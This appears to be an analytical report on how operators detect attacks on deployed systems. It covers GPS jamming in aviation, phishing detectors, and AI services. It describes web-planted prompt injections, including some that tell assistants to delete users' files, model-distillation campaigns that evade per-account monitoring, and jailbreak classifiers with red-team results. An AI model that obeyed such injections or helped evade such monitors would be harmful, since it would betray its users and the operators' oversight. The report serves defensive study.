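Official investigators have reported interference in two fatal accidents but have not found that it caused either crash. An Azerbaijan Airlines flight from Baku to Grozny crashed in Kazakhstan on December 25, 2024, killing at least 38 of the 67 people on board. According to Hunt's account of the preliminary report by Kazakhstan's transport ministry, the crew lost GPS and reported "pull up" warnings near Grozny, where fog made it difficult to land using beacons. After two failed attempts to land, they turned back, and the aircraft later lost its primary control systems.

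In October 2025, Russian President Vladimir Putin said that Russian air-defence missiles had exploded near the aircraft. Figuet and Faragher both think the aircraft would probably have landed at Grozny if its satellite navigation had worked. Their judgement is reasonable given the sequence of events, but fog also made the landing harder.

The second accident involved jamming. An air ambulance crashed in New Mexico on May 14, 2026, killing both pilots and two flight nurses. According to preliminary findings from the US National Transportation Safety Board, summarised in *GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps* (Ryan, 2026), the US military was jamming GPS in the area. The crew and three other aircraft reported losing GPS, and the crew asked controllers for headings. A controller asked the military to stop the jamming before clearing the air ambulance for a visual approach.

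The Department of the Interior's safety bulletin *GPS Interference Testing* (2026) says the jamming may have contributed to the crew's loss of navigation. FlightSafety's *GNSS Interference a Growing Threat in the U.S* notes that the preliminary report does not establish how much the jamming contributed to the accident. The investigation is still under way and has not determined a probable cause.

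### Gaps in monitoring

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, examined how the FAA deals with threats to aviation's radio signals. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) found that the FAA had identified spoofing and jamming as threats but had no defined way to detect all such threats in real time. The FAA can therefore investigate incidents only after somebody has reported them. Ryan reports that seven of the eight radio-dependent systems GAO selected had no completed formal risk assessment.

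These findings concern the FAA's oversight of US airspace and its communications, and do not measure how well aircraft receivers detect spoofing. GAO reports in *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* that tools for continuous monitoring exist but the FAA does not have them, and that FAA officials cited budget constraints as a key reason. The Department of Transportation accepted all nine of GAO's recommendations on the FAA's behalf.

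GAO reports that in 2022, spoofing around Dallas confused controllers and delayed more than 230 departures, and jamming at Denver made aircraft navigation less accurate. It also describes a truck driver who accidentally interfered with GPS equipment at Newark Airport in 2012. A real-time monitor might have detected all three disturbances, but someone would still have had to find each transmitter to learn whether the interference was an attack.

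GAO also found weaknesses in the text messages that pilots and controllers exchange. An attacker could, for example, send a false message cancelling a flight's clearance. According to *Senator warns FAA over insecure air traffic control links*, the two messaging systems were developed before modern security was common and lack standard encryption. GAO recommends strengthening authentication, which lets the receiving system verify who sent a message. This is a better defence than a residual test, which would help little because a controller's messages can't be predicted from physics.

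Aircraft makers have begun to collect data on interference from the aircraft themselves. *Boeing's Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI* (Thomas, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) describes Boeing's GPS Event Monitor, which logs the symptoms of interference and the aircraft's position when they occurred. Such a log can show which symptoms are common and where, but it can't by itself provide a true-positive rate, because spoofing that causes no recognisable symptom isn't recorded.

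Planned military tests could help fill this gap. According to the Department of the Interior, the US military and the FAA routinely conduct jamming and spoofing tests, so the testers know exactly when and where they transmitted false signals. Comparing their records with the logs of aircraft in range would show how many exposures an onboard monitor detected. Flights in areas without interference could supply the false-positive rate, and 10,000 independent flights without a false alarm would put that rate below about 0.03% per flight. The result would still apply only to the kinds of signal the military transmitted.

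## Observation of deployed AI services, and what operators report

Companies that run AI services rarely have as complete a record of attacks on those services as the military has of its own jamming tests. They can count only the attacks they notice, and most published figures are a company's own count.

### Prompt injections on public web pages

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections that people had planted on public web pages. Its security staff used Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages from the English-speaking web. They narrowed down each snapshot in three steps:

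1. Search for phrases that are common in injections, such as "if you are an AI".
2. Have Gemini, Google's language model, judge the purpose of the text and whether it fits the rest of the page.
3. Have people review the results.

Most of the pages that a simple search found were harmless research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection. The same kind of text misled the detectors in Shire and Kim's tests.

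Many of the remaining injections were also fairly innocent. Some website owners wanted to change an assistant's tone as a joke or add context to AI summaries of their pages. Others wanted assistants to recommend their business, or wanted AI agents to stay away. A few injections tried to steal data, and several sites contained instructions for an assistant to delete the user's files. Google judged that most of these came from individuals experimenting or playing pranks, and found little sign of the advanced methods researchers have published.

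The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no counts. If the counts were small, such as a rise from 25 pages to 33, the increase could easily be due to chance. The snapshots also vary in size, and Google does not say whether it adjusted for this. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how fast the threat is growing.

Each step of the search can also lose real attacks. If every step kept 80% of the malicious pages that reached it, only 51% would be left at the end. The first step would miss an injection phrased in unusual words, leaving it among the billions of ordinary pages. The archive leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, and it contains no private emails, which agents also read.

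Google staff did the final review, and the company sells AI systems that such injections could harm. Another team could repeat the search because the archive is public, but would have to choose most of the search phrases itself. Even a perfect count would show only which injections people had planted. Measuring how often AI agents read and followed them would require examining the agents' logs, and Google published no figures on this with its search.

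### Campaigns to copy models

AI companies have published more about attempts to copy their models. The usual method is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies legitimately distill their own models, but most forbid competitors from doing so.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying from its Claude models. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

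| Company accused | Exchanges | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, request metadata traced to individual researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, signs in the infrastructure, timing that matched the company's product plans |

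The main warning signs were very large volumes of requests about a few subjects, highly repetitive prompts, and content that would be especially useful for training a model. A request for expert data analysis looks ordinary unless tens of thousands of variations on it arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Another sign was that nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

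The totals average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy honest customer could easily reach in a few months. A monitor that scored each account separately would therefore have had trouble detecting the copying, as in the earlier example of 400 queries split among 40 accounts. Anthropic says it has built tools to find coordinated activity across many accounts. But one reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests, so some of the network's traffic came from people who weren't copying anything.

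Anthropic says it is highly confident about who was behind each campaign. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms, which helps corroborate the attribution. However, Anthropic has published no error rates for its detectors and names no outside auditor. It also has a clear interest in making these accusations, since the accused companies are competitors and the same post argues for limits on chip exports to China. China has rejected such accusations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that the American companies also face accusations of training on other people's data without permission.

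In September 2026, three US government agencies backed the companies' account. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* named the same three companies and added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies may have intelligence that the AI companies lack, but they may also have relied largely on the companies' records, so this is not necessarily independent confirmation. The agencies say the copiers spread their requests over several providers to avoid detection at any single point. Each provider then sees only part of a campaign, so providers have good reason to share what they find.

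OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, 2026, describes an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning, the internal record of how a model works through a task. OpenAI observed the earliest activity in the first week of July, but the campaign may have started earlier.

OpenAI now acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week over attempts to copy its models' internal reasoning, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), a Spanish news report on a company post from November. The report gives no figure for accounts closed by mistake. If the company acted against 20,000 accounts in a week and was wrong about 1% of them, 200 honest customers would be affected.

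The same report describes an internal OpenAI test with automated attacks that adapted to the system's responses. Attempts to recover the reasoning behind an earlier request succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. These are large improvements in how well the safeguards protect the reasoning, but the test did not measure what share of real campaigns OpenAI notices.

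Some copying may be undetectable in a provider's traffic. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign actors have bought logs of other people's conversations from legitimate accounts. Every query in such a log could come from an honest customer, so monitoring queries would not reveal the copying. A fall in banned accounts could therefore mean that copying had declined or that the copiers had changed their method.

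### Attack classifiers on live traffic

Anthropic has also published figures for classifiers that screen requests to Claude for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to provide help it is supposed to refuse. The attacker is usually the user.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested the first version of the classifiers on 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude's ordinary users. The classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic's summary, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, describes the increase as not statistically significant. In automated tests, the classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

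The newer system works in two stages. A linear probe, which is a simple formula applied to Claude's internal activity, scores every exchange as Claude writes its answer. This takes almost no extra computation because the model has already produced the activity. If the score passes a threshold, a separate language model examines the exchange, and the system combines the two logits:

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

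For example, if the probe gives an exchange a logit of 2 and the language model gives it −3, the result is −0.25. The probe's positive logit marks the exchange as suspicious, but the language model's negative logit outweighs it.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026) ran this system in shadow mode, scoring real requests without acting on the scores, on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

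The researchers contrast this 0.05% with the first version's 0.38%, but the first is a percentage of queries and the second is a percentage of conversations, which can contain many queries. If a typical conversation had five queries, refusing 0.05% of queries could affect up to 0.25% of conversations. Their comparison of several designs is more informative. A system like the first version refused 0.073% of live queries, and an intermediate version refused 0.036%. The final system refused more queries than the intermediate one but needed about an eighth of the computation.

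The 0.05% is the share of all queries that were flagged, including any real attacks the system caught, so the false-positive rate was at most about 0.05%. That is 20 times lower than the 1% in the earlier example of a service with a million daily inputs. Cunningham and colleagues do not report how many of the flagged queries were real attacks, so precision is unknown and could vary widely. If a million queries included 100 attacks, and the system caught 95 of them and flagged 500 queries in total, its precision would be 19%. If there were 400 attacks and it caught 380 with the same number of flags, its precision would be 76%.

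An average over all users can also hide a much higher rate for some of them. Most people never ask Claude about toxins or pathogens, while a microbiologist may do so every day. The researchers found that the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, but they did not report a refusal rate for scientists using the complete system.

To look for missed attacks, Anthropic had people try to break the system. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness, defined as an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Testers had found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the older design. At that rate, testers would find an average of 3.7 in 198,000 attempts, but they would find one or none about 12% of the time. The newer system is probably harder to break, but one success is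 too few to establish by how much.

The testers' skill also matters. Nobody in the reward programme found an attack that got the intermediate version to answer all eight questions in detail, but experts outside the programme, using automated tools and substantial effort, found attacks that worked across many questions.

All the researchers work at Anthropic, which sells the model that the classifiers protect. The UK and US governments' AI testing institutes tried to break various versions of the system, but the figures for live traffic come only from Anthropic. Nobody can tell from those figures how many jailbreaks the system missed, because missed jailbreaks are among the 99.95% of queries it didn't flag.

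### Phishing pages in real use

Phishing detectors offer a better chance to compare real attacks with laboratory ones, because criminals have tried to get past them for years. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no evidence of a real incident caused by adversarial examples. They then asked a security company for data from a detector in daily use.

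In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 pages, and experts had to sort them by hand. (This seems to be the phishing case from the NIST taxonomy, though NIST puts the number at 4,600.) The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. When the researchers examined a small subset of the rest, they found simple tricks that attackers have used for decades.

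Laboratory attacks such as PGD rely on gradients, which are calculations used to find the small changes that will most increase a model's error. Apruzzese and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used gradients, though they can't prove that real attackers never do. They attribute most of the detector's failures to natural changes that its developers could not have predicted.

Their data would probably have missed a successful attack of that kind. In Kalita and Singh's experiments, PGD often left the classifier very confident in its wrong answer. A phishing page that the detector classified as harmless with high confidence would not have been among the uncertain pages. The study is good evidence that simple tricks work on a commercial detector, but much weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are rare.

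*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes how a detector at a large security company sorts web pages. The detector compares each page with the websites of well-known brands. It marks the page as phishing if its confidence that the page imitates one of them is high, and treats the page as harmless if its confidence is low. Analysts review the pages in between, and their decisions help to improve the detector.

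The company gave hundreds of phishing pages from the middle group to the researchers, who showed a selection to 126 people without mentioning phishing. Some pages deceived most participants, including IT experts, while most people easily recognised others as fake. A detector's true-positive rate counts all missed pages equally, but a crude imitation of a bank does far less harm than a convincing one. An operator could therefore prevent more harm by catching the pages that deceive people than by catching the most pages.

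Detectors have also performed worse in larger tests on real phishing pages than in laboratory tests. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, tested seven detectors on about 451,000 real pages collected between July 2021 and July 2023. They report a performance drop of 20.7% compared with curated collections. One detector had a detection accuracy of 78% but also flagged 93% of legitimate pages.

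They then examined 6,000 failures by hand. Some attackers exploited weaknesses in the steps a detector follows, while others made simple changes to a page's appearance. In further tests, both simple changes and laboratory-style perturbations seriously weakened detectors that rely on logos. An operator who defends only against gradient-based attacks would therefore remain open to much easier ones. The phishing pages came from a list of reported addresses, so the test excluded any that nobody had reported. The 2,500 legitimate samples were monthly copies of only 100 websites, which makes the false-positive rates less certain than the sample size suggests.

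An attacker's own time may matter more than the number of queries, which laboratory studies often use to measure effort. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 contest to fool a phishing detector, in which the winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit a solution. The first to submit was the third-placed team, which needed 608. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal in a hurry might well prefer the faster method, even though its extra queries would give a monitor more to notice.

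### Estimating what a monitor missed

Reports from a second source can reveal some of the attacks that a monitor misses. *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, by Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, covers ten months of phishing emails at five companies. The emails had passed every security filter, and the companies learned of them only because recipients reported them. Emails that fooled both the filters and the recipients would be missing from the study.

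If a monitor and a group of people examine the same traffic independently, an operator can estimate how many attacks both missed. Wildlife researchers use the same method to count animals. If the monitor finds n₁ attacks, people find n₂, and m attacks appear on both lists, the estimated total is

$$N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose the monitor finds 90 attacks, users report 50, and 30 are on both lists. The monitor has found 30 of the 50 attacks that users reported, or 60%. If it also finds 60% of all other attacks, then there were 150 attacks in total. The two lists contain 110 different attacks, so about 40 are on neither.

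This estimate is too low if attacks that are easy for the monitor to detect are also easy for people to detect, which seems likely. The method also requires the monitor to run in shadow mode, at least on a sample of the traffic, because users can't report an email that the filter has already removed. Shadow mode puts those users at risk because it lets attacks through.

This method would be harder to apply to copying campaigns because ordinary customers never see one another's queries. Other AI companies could act as the second observer if they compared lists of suspicious actors. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI companies, but neither it nor OpenAI has published an estimate of how many campaigns it missed.

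### What practitioners and analysts say

Little public information exists about how many organisations monitor their AI systems for attacks. In *Adversarial Machine Learning: Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed staff at 28 organisations about how they secured machine-learning systems. Staff at 25 of them said they lacked the right tools. A 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, *"Why do so?"*, asked 139 practitioners about their concerns and about attacks on such systems. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the title phrase as practitioners' reply when asked whether they secured their systems.

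Both studies predate companies' widespread use of AI agents, so attitudes may well have changed. Neither gives a current figure for the share of operators who check live inputs for attacks, and there seems to be no newer public survey that does.

Research on security analysts gives some idea of what happens to the alarms. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 people and interviewed 21 who worked in security operations centres, where staff watch an organisation's networks for attacks, about the alarms they dealt with and how they checked them. The participants complained of too many false alarms but attributed most of them to what the researchers call benign triggers. In these cases, the tool correctly detected the behaviour it was built to detect, but the behaviour had a legitimate explanation, such as an administrator scanning the company's own network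 for weaknesses.

The security articles in Google's search are a similar case because they contain text that could work as an injection, so even a more accurate text detector would flag them. To dismiss these alarms quickly, analysts need context such as who wrote the text and why it is on the page.

The study collected opinions from a small group and didn't measure how often tired analysts dismiss real attacks. There seems to be no similar research on people who review alarms from AI attack detectors, just as nobody has measured how false terrain warnings affect pilots. The workload could be heavy. If a service with a million queries a day flagged 0.05% of them and staff spent five minutes on each, the reviews would take about 42 hours a day. Anthropic's classifiers avoid this workload by refusing requests automatically, but nobody may notice the wrong refusals.

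### Official requirements

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including inputs designed to make a model fail. The article sets no minimum true-positive rate or maximum false-positive rate. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from December 2, 2027, to systems for listed sensitive uses, including hiring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

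In the United States, NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks is voluntary guidance that describes many detection methods and their weaknesses. For prompt injection, it suggests that designers assume an attack is possible whenever a model reads untrusted text, and limit what the model can then do. For example, an email assistant that must ask its user before forwarding messages to a new address has some protection even when the detector misses the attack.
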